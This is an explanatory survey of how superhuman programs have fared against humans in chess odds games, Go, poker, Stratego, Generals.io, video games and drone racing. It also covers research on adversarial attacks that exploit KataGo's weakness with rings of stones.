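In early 2026 the developers offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could outscore a program that starts without its queen, while its opponent starts without a knight, over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games with three minutes per player plus one second per move. Only Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, made a winning score, and he lost more games than he won on his first day. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that beating the program took more than 70 moves on average, which is difficult to play well in so little time. Kaufman expects the program's results to get worse with every minute added to the clock.

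People who beat these programs mostly won by keeping the game simple. Navara played through more than 250 of the program's games before his match. *GM David Navara* (Sadler, 2024) lists the rules Navara set himself, which included keeping his king safe, exchanging queens when possible and watching the clock. In Jerusalem no one won a game with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by an engine on Lichess, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. Although a rook is a decisive advantage between masters, it left these players room for hardly any mistakes.

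### What people learned from the machines

Shin's 50-move sequence came from a decade of study with Go programs, and wider evidence suggests that such study has changed how professionals play. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a Go program to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The moves improved after superhuman programs appeared. Players also departed from known sequences more often, and their new moves tended to be better than before.

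Some of the new ideas came directly from the machines. Silver recalls that AlphaGo Zero, a successor trained without human games, first rediscovered the standard corner sequences people developed over centuries. It then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professionals now study. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) summarises later research, which also found that players' choices converged on fewer patterns. This is compatible with more novelty, since a move can be new to the game and then become widely popular.

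Cerioli and colleagues studied a different aspect of play, which is how many unresolved and interdependent problems professionals leave on the board. They treated each group of stones and each contested area as a point in a network. To see which of them depended on each other, they added a stone at a random empty point and recorded how KataGo's forecast of who would own each part of the board changed. They repeated this many times. The strength of the link between two elements i and j is

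w(i, j) = e^(−d/L) × |average of Δi × Δj| × √(Ei × Ej) / 19,

where d is the distance between them, L is a length that shrinks as the board fills up, and Δi and Δj are the changes in forecast ownership. Ei and Ej depend on the number of empty points next to a group or the size of a contested area.

The tension of a position is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links between its elements, and it is high when many strong links connect the same elements. For example, if three groups are all linked to one another with strength 0.5, the tension is 1, but if only two of them are linked, it is 0.5. When tension is high, a player can't deal with one part of the board without affecting others.

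Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007. It started to rise around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has remained above its old level. It is now close to the tension in games between copies of Leela Zero, another superhuman Go program. Greater skill alone does not explain the rise, because higher-ranked players have less tension in their games than lower-ranked players. Beginners' games have the most because they involve many small fights at close quarters.

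Cerioli and colleagues conclude that people learned from AI to handle complexity. The timing supports this only in part. The rise began eight years before AlphaGo's match with Lee, when the best Go programs were still much weaker than professionals, who could learn little from them. Nearly all professionals began using the new programs at about the same time, so there is no group of non-users to compare them with. More complex play is also not necessarily better. In balanced positions, professionals' error rates rose steadily through the late middle of the game, while the programs' error rates stayed low.

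### Whether the gap has narrowed

People can improve without catching up, because the programs improve too. After Shin's match, the commentator Park Jung-sang pointed to human improvement, saying that without ten years of learning from AI, even three stones would have been difficult for a human player. Finding out whether the gap has narrowed would require matches with the same handicap and time limits in different years, and Shin's match has no earlier counterpart. The Korea Times says the gap has widened since 2016, but Shin's unexpectedly good result makes it hard to say by how much.

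The chess matches allow a better comparison because Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings and both played with an extra knight, nine months apart. At three minutes plus two seconds per move, Navara scored 4½ out of 6 and Liang 2 out of 10. By the Elo formula, this is a swing of about 430 points in the machine's favour, though the figure is rough because there were so few games.

Results at slower time limits support the same conclusion. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) notes that an older engine, Komodo Dragon, had scored 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses in three knight-odds matches with grandmasters. The new Leela network scored 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, at 15 minutes per game plus ten seconds per move.

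Between Navara's match and Liang's, the developers replaced an ordinary Leela network with one trained for handicap games. Much of the change therefore came from teaching the program to exploit people, and may be a poor guide to its strength in games without a handicap. The gap a handicap measures depends on how well the machine plays from behind, which is another reason to be cautious about Shin's two stones.

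Studying with a machine also gives a professional little lasting advantage over other professionals, who can do the same. Speelman observes that Kasparov was once far ahead of his rivals in opening preparation, but that computers have since perhaps levelled the field because every top player has excellent software. Players now look for moves that an engine ranks below the best but that an opponent may not have analysed, so that the opponent must work out the replies alone at the board. An engine's advice is useful only if the player can remember it, and a position that is good for an engine may be too complicated for a person to play.

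### A weak player that beats KataGo

Shin needed months of study and two extra stones to win a close match against KataGo, but a much weaker player can beat some versions of the program without a handicap by exploiting a flaw. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found the flaw by training a second program solely to defeat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

The attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a program in ordinary self-play searches as if its opponent chose moves the same way it does. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal workings.

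The first attack exploited the scoring rules that computer programs use. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker led KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under those rules. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing too early, the same attacker lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new attacker against the corrected program, which exposed a more serious weakness.

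In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new attacker builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not defend it, and often rates its winning chances above 99% until one move before the capture. It then loses the game because it has lost so many stones.

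Searching more before each move helped KataGo less than one might expect. Without search, it lost all 1,048 games to this attacker. When it examined 4,096 positions per move, which Wang and colleagues estimate makes it much stronger than any human player, it still lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games.

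The attacker beats KataGo but is otherwise a poor player and loses to human amateurs. Since KataGo beats those amateurs, the results form a cycle, which Elo ratings cannot represent.

People can use the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the study's authors, learned it from the attacker's games. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would be enough for a human professional to beat anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several leading programs, including ELF OpenGo and Tencent's FineArt.

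However, another program discovered this weakness. Professionals and amateurs had been playing and studying with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness. Training the attacking program took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics processor, about 14% of the computing that went into KataGo.

One possible explanation is that the network learned a shortcut. In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer suggests that the network judges a group's safety by passing information about empty points from each stone to its neighbours. That would give the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases but could go wrong when the stones form a closed loop. Large loops are uncommon in self-play, so training would rarely correct the error.

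### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began using positions with such rings as the starting point for 0.08% of its training games. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of 400 games against the same network examining 4,096 positions per move.

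*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own training, which by then included more of these positions. A new attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. The developers added examples of that attack to the training, but another attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. This attacker's rings were larger and longer than the earlier ones.

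Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that did not use rings. KataGo would needlessly offer two stones for capture, expecting to take one back, but a rule against repeating positions made the recapture illegal. The attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but worked less well against deeper search.

The second defence, which alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, made attacks harder but did not prevent them. The final version of KataGo reliably beat the attackers from earlier rounds. The last attacker, after using about a quarter as much computing as the defence, still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A separate attacker, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096.

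The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, a suspected cause of its vulnerability. Convolutional networks build up their view of the board from small neighbouring areas. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It played at about the level of top professionals and won two of three games against professional players. A version of the ring attack beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 positions per move.

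The type of network is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although a much larger transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the method used in poker, might avoid the problem, but it is hard to apply to a game as large as Go. Training against many more attacks might also work. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so ways of finding attacks with less computing would help the defender too.

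### Average and worst-case strength

Match scores and ratings measure a program's average strength, while exploitability measures its worst-case performance. KataGo is far above human level on average, but an amateur could beat it even after giving it a nine-stone handicap. Tseng and colleagues point out that even novices can learn to defend against the ring attack once someone explains it to them, so on this type of position KataGo was worse than a beginner who knew about the attack.

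In a zero-sum contest, the opponent gains from finding the situations a program handles worst, whereas in many other uses of software these are rare because no one is looking for them. Go should have been one of the easier games in which to build a program without such weaknesses, since the rules allow only a limited number of moves and the program trains entirely against an opponent that plays to win. Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may nevertheless be unusually vulnerable. They did not test chess engines.

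Shin seems to have won without any such trick. Newspaper accounts of his games describe a memorised opening, a well-timed attack and solid territorial play, so his match is evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength. It does not show whether the 2026 version would still be vulnerable to a new kind of ring, and Tseng and colleagues tested no version later than the one from May 2024.

A person who wants to use a weakness also needs the program to stay the same long enough to study it. One player describes in a Lichess post how he found winning lines against the knight-odds program by trial and error. He aimed for sharp, well-known openings that open the position quickly, and kept trying until he had a decisive advantage. The Go attacks also relied on a fixed copy of the program. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program could defend itself by continuing to learn while opponents look for weaknesses,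 which would make an exploit less useful the more often someone used it.

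## Matches in poker and other games with hidden information

Professional poker players, like the researchers who attacked KataGo, searched for weaknesses in their computer opponents at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which a player may bet any amount up to all of their chips. The professionals beat the program Claudico in 2015 but lost heavily in 2017 to its successor, Libratus, which repaired its strategy each night.

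Machines had caught up earlier in limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet. Ganzfried (2015) recounts in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* that in 2007 the program Polaris won one, lost two and tied one of four 500-hand matches against professionals. The next year an improved version won three, lost two and tied one.

### Claudico

Ganzfried, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Claudico at Carnegie Mellon University. In April and May 2015 it played 20,000 hands against each of four leading specialists at a Pittsburgh casino. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers used each deal twice. One professional played it against Claudico while a partner in another room played it with the two sides' cards swapped.

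Ganzfried reports that the professionals' winning margin of 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands was statistically significant at the 90% level but not the 95% level, which implies a standard error of at least 4.7. Spice and Watts (2015) called the match a statistical tie in the university's press release, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*. That description was generous to Claudico, because a result that narrowly misses the usual threshold is still evidence that the humans were better.

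The four professionals' results against Claudico varied widely. Bjorn Li won 529,033 of the team's 732,713 chips, while Jason Les lost to Claudico. Top professionals sometimes lose to one another by more than Claudico lost to the team. Doug Polk, another of the four, had once beaten a fellow professional by 24.67 big blinds per 100 hands over 15,000 hands. He called Claudico a good player but not a top one.

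One of Claudico's weaknesses came from rounding. Its developers had solved a simplified game with only a few bet sizes, which took several months on 961 processor cores. When an opponent bet some other amount, Claudico treated it as one of the two nearest sizes in the simplified game. If the actual bet was x, and the nearest sizes were A below it and B above it, all as fractions of the pot, Claudico chose A with probability

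f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / [(B − A)(1 + x)].

Suppose an opponent bets 100 chips into a pot of 500, so x is 0.2, and the nearest sizes are no bet and a quarter of the pot. Then f is 0.05 / (0.25 × 1.2), or 1/6. One time in six, Claudico would respond as if the opponent had not bet.

Errors from rounding bet sizes could grow during a hand. In one example, Claudico had put in almost 10,000 of its 20,000 chips, but rounding led it to play as if it had put in only about 7,000. It folded, although it had a 33% chance of winning and needed only about 25% to make a call profitable. Adding more bet sizes to the simplified game would have reduced the problem but made the game too large to solve.

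### How Libratus worked

*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes Libratus, which had three main parts: a strategy for the whole game, a method for refining that strategy during play, and a process for repairing it overnight.

Libratus computed the overall strategy, called the blueprint, before the match. No-limit hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, too many for a computer to visit even once. Brown and Sandholm therefore limited the number of bet sizes and grouped similar hands in the last two of the four betting rounds, sorting the 2.4 billion possibilities in the final round into 1.25 million groups. Libratus then played against itself using a version of counterfactual regret minimisation that sampled lines of play and usually skipped actions with very poor results.

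Libratus's blueprint was detailed enough for the first two betting rounds. From the third round on, Libratus used it only to estimate what each hand was worth, and calculated a more precise strategy during play. Claudico had also calculated its strategy during play in the final round, but it assumed that its opponent had followed the blueprint up to that point. An opponent can exploit this assumption by playing differently.

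Libratus mostly used a safer method. For each hand h that the opponent might hold, it considered

margin(h) = value of h to the opponent under the blueprint − the most the opponent can win with h against the new strategy.

In the version that Brown and Sandholm analyse, the program maximises the smallest margin. Suppose that under the blueprint a strong hand is worth 2 chips to the opponent and a weak one −1. A new strategy that lowers these values to 1.5 and −1.2 has margins of 0.5 and 0.2, so the opponent is worse off with either hand. A strategy that lowers the strong hand's value to 0.5 but raises the weak hand's value to 0 has margins of 1.5 and −1. The program would reject it because the opponent could gain by reaching this position with more weak hands.

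The method depends on good estimates of what the hands are worth. If the estimates are wrong by at most Δ, the resulting strategy's exploitability is at most 2Δ higher than the lowest the program could achieve by changing only this part of its play.

According to *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017), Libratus recalculated its strategy when it reached the third betting round and after every later bet by the opponent, so it didn't need to round the opponent's bets in those rounds. In small versions of poker, where Brown and Sandholm could measure exploitability exactly, calculating a response instead of rounding cut exploitability by more than a factor of ten.

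Libratus did better against Baby Tartanian8, the strongest earlier program, when it added calculations during play to its blueprint strategy. The blueprint alone lost by 0.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a 95% margin of error of 1.5. With the added calculations, Libratus won by 6.3, with a margin of error of 2.8.

Libratus still rounded unusual bets in the first two betting rounds, a weakness that the overnight repairs addressed. At the end of each day, it identified bet sizes that the professionals had used often in the first round and that were far from any in the blueprint. It calculated responses to some of them overnight and added those that were ready by morning. The additions were meant to work against any opponent rather than to exploit the professionals' mistakes, since exploiting them could have opened new weaknesses.

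### The 2017 match

In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Dong Kim, Jason Les, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. Kim and Les had also played Claudico. Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands overall and beat each of the four players. Brown and Sandholm calculate a p-value of 0.0002, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. The organisers guaranteed each professional $20,000 and divided another $120,000 according to how far each finished above the worst of the four.

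The professionals had more information than poker players usually get. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Brown says his team gave them a record of all the cards Libratus had held that day. In ordinary play, perhaps a third of hands end with players showing their cards. According to Communications of the ACM, the professionals mainly looked for weaknesses, and did well at times before losing.

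The nightly repairs to Libratus make it harder to judge from the match how exploitable it was. The professionals may have found real weaknesses that were repaired before they could profit much from them. With the repairs, Libratus was clearly better than the four professionals over 20 days. We can't tell whether the professionals could eventually have beaten an unchanged copy, as Go players did with KataGo.

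Libratus also made very large bets, sometimes many times the size of the pot. Brown recalls that these "overbets" left professionals thinking for minutes even when they held the second-best possible hand. Most strong players had avoided overbets because they associated them with bad players. Claudico had made them too, and Polk was puzzled that it would bet $19,000 to win $700.

The small poker game in which the bettor knows whether their hand will win shows why such bets can be good. If the bettor may bet s times the pot, their average profit at equilibrium is

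s / [2(1 + s)].

This is 0.25 for a bet the size of the pot, 0.33 for twice the pot and 0.49 for 50 times the pot, but the largest bet requires almost as many bluffs as winning hands, and the opponent should call it only about 2% of the time. A player who makes huge bets only with strong hands gains little because opponents can fold. Real hands are rarely certain to win or lose, so overbets are useful in fewer situations than the formula implies.

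### Pluribus and six-player poker

Most people play poker at tables with more than two players, where an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player will avoid losing on average. Brown and Sandholm nevertheless used similar methods for Pluribus, their 2019 program for six-player no-limit hold'em. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist who did not work on Pluribus, said in Scientific American's *Humans Fold* that it had not been clear whether the two-player techniques would be enough to reach the highest professional level.

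Pluribus computed its blueprint by playing against copies of itself for eight days on one 64-core server, at a cost of about $144. During play it searched only part of the way to the end of a hand. Beyond that point, it assumed each player would choose among the blueprint and three variants of it, one that folded more often, one that called more often and one that raised more often. Before acting, it calculated what it would do with every hand it might hold, so that its bets would not reveal its actual cards.

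Pluribus ran on two ordinary processors. It used 12,400 core hours to develop its strategies, compared with about 15 million for Libratus, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019).

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats. In one, five professionals played against a single copy for 10,000 hands over 12 days. They came from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. Each professional used a fixed alias, so opponents could learn a player's habits without knowing who the player was. The professionals shared $50,000, each earning $0.40 to $1.60 per hand depending on results.

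In the other format, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. Each received $2,000, and whoever did better received another $2,000. The copies were not told which player was human and could not deliberately cooperate against him. Elias lost 4.0 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.2. Ferguson lost 2.5, with a standard error of 2.0, so his result alone is weak evidence that Pluribus was better.

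The table compares the main no-limit matches. The standard errors for Claudico and Libratus are estimates from the reported significance levels.

| Program | Format | Hands | Program's result, big blinds per 100 hands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | two players | 80,000 | −9.2 | at least 4.7 |
| Libratus, 2017 | two players | 120,000 | +14.7 | about 4 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | five humans, one copy | 10,000 | +4.8 after correction for luck | 2.5 |
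| Pluribus, 2019 | one human, five copies | 10,000 | +3.2 after correction for luck | 1.5 |

### How 10,000 hands became informative

Pluribus lost chips to the five professionals. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, report an uncorrected loss of 7.0 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 8.8. The result becomes a win of 4.8 only after correction with the method Burch and colleagues developed to remove luck from poker scores.

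The method corrects for a program's own random choices as well as for lucky cards. Suppose Pluribus bluffs with probability 0.25 and checks with probability 0.75, and that the estimated values of these actions are 5 chips and 1 chip. The weighted average is 2 chips. If Pluribus happens to bluff, the method subtracts 3 from its score, and if it checks, the method adds 1. These corrections average 0.25 × (−3) + 0.75 × 1 = 0, so they don't favour Pluribus. They depend on the exact probability of each action, which can't be known for a human player. Brown and Sandholm therefore could not reliably estimate how much each of the 13 professionals had won or lost.

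The correction cut the standard error from 8.8 to 2.5, which was equivalent to playing (8.8/2.5)², or about 12, times as many hands. The gap between the two results, 11.8 big blinds per 100 hands, is also plausible. It is about 1.3 times the uncorrected standard error, so moderately bad luck for Pluribus would be enough to explain it.

However, the correction can mislead if someone chooses the estimated values after seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm showed this with the Pluribus hands. When they chose values that made the scores vary as little as possible, every player appeared to win more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. With other values, they could "prove" both that each player had won and that each had lost. The remedy is to fix the values before the match.

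Kim and Sandholm say that the 2019 analysis was correct and that they know of no published study that broke this rule. Sandholm helped create Pluribus, so this is not an independent check. Outsiders cannot fully repeat the calculation because Pluribus's probabilities are not public. When Kim and Sandholm used only the public hand records, their estimates ranged from a loss of 9.8 to one of 2.2, with standard errors of 7.5 or more, so the public data neither confirm nor contradict the reported win.

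### Whether the professionals had enough time

Even the corrected result against five professionals is only moderately strong. Brown and Sandholm used a one-sided test, which checks only whether Pluribus was winning, and obtained a p-value of 0.028. A two-sided test, which also checks whether it was losing, would give about 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result against Elias and Ferguson is significant under either test, and the two experiments together are good evidence that Pluribus was better than the professionals it faced.

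These results do not show that the program was better than every opponent. At a six-player table, a program can profit from the weakest players while another player wins more. The format with five copies of the program avoids this problem, but only two people took part.

The professionals also had little time to find weaknesses in Pluribus. Five of the 13 played in each of the 10,000 hands, so each professional played about 3,800 hands on average, compared with 30,000 for each of Libratus's opponents. Pluribus did not adapt to the professionals, so in principle they could have learned to exploit it.

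Brown and Sandholm argue that Pluribus's steady results suggest the professionals found no weakness, but this is weak evidence. If the standard error for the whole match was 2.5 big blinds per 100 hands, it was about 3.5 for each half and 5 for the difference between the halves. The professionals could have improved by 5 big blinds per 100 hands from the first half to the second, enough to erase Pluribus's advantage, and the change would have been only one standard error.

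Older poker programs had large weaknesses that ordinary matches did not measure. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports tests of two strong programs, Hyperborean and Slumbot, against an opponent designed to exploit their strategies. In the worst cases, they lost more than 400 big blinds per 100 hands, several times what they would have lost by folding every hand. Claudico, like them, relied on a simplified version of the game, yet the professionals beat it by only 9 big blinds per 100 hands. Libratus and Pluribus calculated much more during play, which should have removed many such weaknesses, but their matches with people cannot show how many remained.

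### Ataraxos and Stratego

Texas hold'em hides relatively little information. An opponent has one of 1,326 possible pairs of cards, and a program can keep track of them all. A program can't do this in Stratego because the opponent's hidden pieces have far too many possible arrangements. An earlier industrial project had spent millions of dollars on computing without reaching the level of the best human Stratego players.

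Sokota and colleagues solved this problem with Ataraxos, which they described in *Nature* in 2026. One neural network arranges the pieces before the game. Another suggests moves and predicts the result, and a third estimates the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. The third network learned from completed self-play games, in which the true identities were available.

To choose a move, Ataraxos generates plausible arrangements of the hidden pieces and plays out each candidate move from them. In its match against a human, it ran 1,000 of these simulations, each 40 moves deep, in about 1.3 seconds. It then raises the probability of the moves with the best predicted results and picks one at random using the new probabilities. It adjusts the probabilities by almost the same rule as in training, with limits that keep it from becoming too predictable.

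The main training run took one week on 16 graphics processors and included 163 million games. Training the network that predicts hidden pieces took another four days on four processors. Sokota and colleagues estimate that the main run's computing cost was about one five-hundredth of the earlier project's.

Pim Niemeijer, the leading player who faced Ataraxos over three weeks, has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one, for a score of 85%. If the 16 decisive games had been coin tosses, the chance of winning at least 15 would have been

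(16 + 1) / 2^16 ≈ 0.00026.

The games were not independent, because Niemeijer could change his approach as he learned about the program. That should have helped him, since Ataraxos did not adapt. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship. A version for Barrage Stratego, which uses eight pieces per side, won all four of its 50-game series against three of the top four players. These results make it less likely that Niemeijer had a bad series or found the program's style unusually difficult.

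### A real-time strategy game

Generals.io combines hidden information with time pressure. Two players expand their armies across a grid, and each tries to capture the other's base, called the general. Players see only their own squares and those next to them, but a scoreboard shows each side's total land and army size. Both players move at the same time, once every half-second.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, took seven days on four graphics processors to train a program for the two-player version of the game. The program used no human games and received a reward only for winning. An untrained program rarely captures a distant general by accident, so the researchers started training with the two generals close together and gradually moved them apart.

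They also adopted two techniques from Ataraxos. They trained only on the quarter of decisions that turned out most unexpectedly good or bad, which saved time on positions where the result was no longer in doubt. They also averaged the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds of training instead of using the final network. After early training, the averaged version consistently beat the latest one, perhaps because it retained defences against strategies that had since disappeared from self-play.

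The program played on the game's public ladder for two months, winning 946 of 1,147 ranked games (82.5%) and finishing first in all ten weekly standings. Straka and colleagues also report that it beat the two highest-rated humans, winning 189–67 against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, and 32–18 against shimatetsu. These two records include a few games played after the two months.

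By the Elo formula, these scores correspond to advantages of about 180 and 100 points. The best humans still won a substantial share of their games, unlike grandmasters who play chess programs without a handicap. Mithraaaa had 256 games to look for a weakness in a program that did not change, which is a better test than most exhibitions. But the half-second turns leave people little time to think, so the results do not show how much of the advantage came from better judgement and how much from faster decisions.

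### Poker for money

Pluribus showed that a strong poker program no longer needed a supercomputer. Brown and Sandholm published an outline of its algorithms but withheld the code because people play poker commercially. Scientific American reports that releasing it could have spread superhuman programs and seriously disrupted online poker. Withholding the code could only slow their spread, and by 2026 the training company GTO Wizard had a strong program of its own.

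A strong bot would be difficult to recognise from its profits. Anyone who looked only at the chips Pluribus won and lost against the five professionals would have concluded that it was a losing player. The correction for luck that revealed its advantage requires the exact probabilities with which the program chose its actions, and a bot's owner would have no reason to disclose them. A poker site would therefore need other evidence, such as several accounts making the same unusual decisions. A run of losses against an unfamiliar account is also weak evidence that the account is a bot.

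Professionals openly study with such programs. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Brown says that all professional players now train with bots and that this has become a large industry. Players can compare their decisions with those of a solver, which in poker usually means a program that calculates an approximate equilibrium for a particular situation. Brown also says that Libratus made overbets much more popular at high stakes.

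Pluribus often made a "donk bet", opening the betting in a new round after merely calling in the previous one, which professionals had usually considered a mistake. In other cases its play supported conventional advice, such as the advice against merely matching the big blind as a first action. During self-play it stopped doing this except from the small blind, the seat that has already paid half of the big blind. Claudico, which played the two-player game, had done it with almost 10% of its hands. This fits the exception, because the small blind acts first in that game.

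Even after studying a solver's strategy, a person cannot play as the solver does, because they have to remember the recommended frequencies for many situations and then randomise at the table. Elias told Carnegie Mellon University that Pluribus's main strength was mixing its actions randomly and consistently, which most people cannot do.

Professionals can still make money after machines have overtaken them because they earn it from weaker people, but this income is uncertain, so they need savings. At a table with a $10 big blind, a strong professional's usual edge is worth an average of $5,000 over 10,000 hands. With the standard deviation assumed earlier, actual winnings would vary by about $10,000 around that average.

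Solvers could reduce professionals' income by helping their opponents avoid mistakes, but they may also widen the gap between players who study and those who play casually. The records that Potter van Loon and colleagues analysed predate Libratus, so they cannot show which effect has been larger. Bots are a more direct threat than solvers because they compete for the money that weak players lose and can also win from professionals.

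## Contests of reaction speed and physical skill

A machine can beat a person by making better decisions or by acting sooner, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. It is unclear which explains the Generals.io program's results, because its opponents had only half a second per move. One way to find out is to slow the machine to human speed and play again. The developers of two video-game programs did roughly this in 2018 and 2019, after players complained. Builders of racing drones and sports robots have mostly limited other things, such as camera placement or arm speed.

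### Speed limits in video games

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and command dozens of units in real time. In December 2018 DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than either opponent, and took about 350 milliseconds to react.

Players objected that the average hid short bursts in battle, when AlphaStar made more than 1,000 precise actions per minute. A program can act at that rate for five seconds, slow to about 215 actions per minute for the other 55 seconds, and still average 280. AlphaStar also received information about every visible part of the map at once, whereas a person has to move a camera. In January 2019 Komincz beat a version that had to use the camera. He exploited its poor judgement rather than any lack of speed,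 repeatedly flying a few units to the edge of its base and drawing its whole army back each time.

The version of AlphaStar that DeepMind published in October 2019 still saw the game through a camera view and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, which ruled out long bursts of rapid actions. Playing anonymously on the public ladder, it ranked above 99.8% of active players with each of the game's three factions. It could therefore beat nearly everyone without superhuman clicking speed, but this ranking does not show that it was better than the best professionals.

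OpenAI Five was a program that played Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five fight for control of a map. Players complained that the program read positions and health directly from the game's data and could interrupt an attack almost as it began. Before a public match in August 2018, OpenAI lengthened the program's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds and reported no visible change in its play. Later that month the program lost both of its games against professionals at the world championship.

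*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that a later version beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 and won more than 99% of over 7,000 games against the public in an event called OpenAI Arena. Its reaction time was still about 200 milliseconds, so faster reactions cannot explain the improvement since August. However, the matches allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, which made much of OG's knowledge useless.

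### Drone racing

In drone racing, pilots fly small four-propeller aircraft through a series of gates, wearing goggles that show the view from an onboard camera. As recently as 2019, the two best autonomous drones in a million-dollar competition took almost twice as long as a professional pilot, who finished the course in 6 seconds, according to *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023).

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes the first system to race human champions on roughly equal terms. The drone, Swift, learned in a simulator that rewarded it for moving towards the next gate and keeping that gate in view. The researchers then flew it on the real track, measured how its sensors and movements differed from the simulation, and trained it further with those differences included. Three champions practised on the track for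 a week before racing against it. Swift won 15 of 25 races, but it would win at least that many about one time in five if each side were equally likely to win each race.

Swift took 40 milliseconds to respond to what its sensors detected, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots. At its top speed of about 22 metres per second, the drone travels 0.9 metres in 40 milliseconds and 4.8 metres in 220. Swift also left the starting podium 120 milliseconds earlier than the pilots on average. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human time, so the early start might account for about a quarter of that lead. Much of the rest came from tighter turns. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift optimised its path over a longer stretch of track, while people plan only about one gate ahead. Planning further ahead would be better judgement, though quick reactions also make tight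 turns easier to control.

The human pilots were better at adjusting their risks. A pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid crashing, but Swift had no information about its opponent and always flew to minimize its expected time. Of its ten defeats, two came from being slower, and in the other eight it hit a gate or the opponent's drone.

Swift raced on its developers' own track, where they had used external cameras to collect training data. An independent competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 banned such aids and gave each autonomous drone one forward-facing camera and a motion sensor. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, from Delft University of Technology. A small neural network controlled the motors directly, updating its commands 500 times per second, and the drone reached 28 metres per second.

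The autonomous drone MonoRace beat three human world champions in successive knockout races. Its best time was 16.59 seconds, compared with 19.14 for the fastest human in the knockout. The clock started at the first gate, so a quick start did not affect these times. But none of its three opponents finished the course, and the organisers recorded no finishing time for MonoRace in the final. The tournament is good evidence that the drone was faster but weak evidence that it was more reliable. Two other autonomous drones failed to finish and lost to human pilots.

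The Delft team could choose between speed and reliability only before a race, by loading a different network, whereas a human pilot can make this choice during the race. The most cautious network took about 23 seconds and completed 88% of 43 flights. A faster one took about 17 seconds and completed five of seven flights. A sensor problem, which the team later corrected, caused both crashes. The cautious network is the better choice if the opponent has already crashed, but it would lose to an opponent who finishes in 20 seconds.

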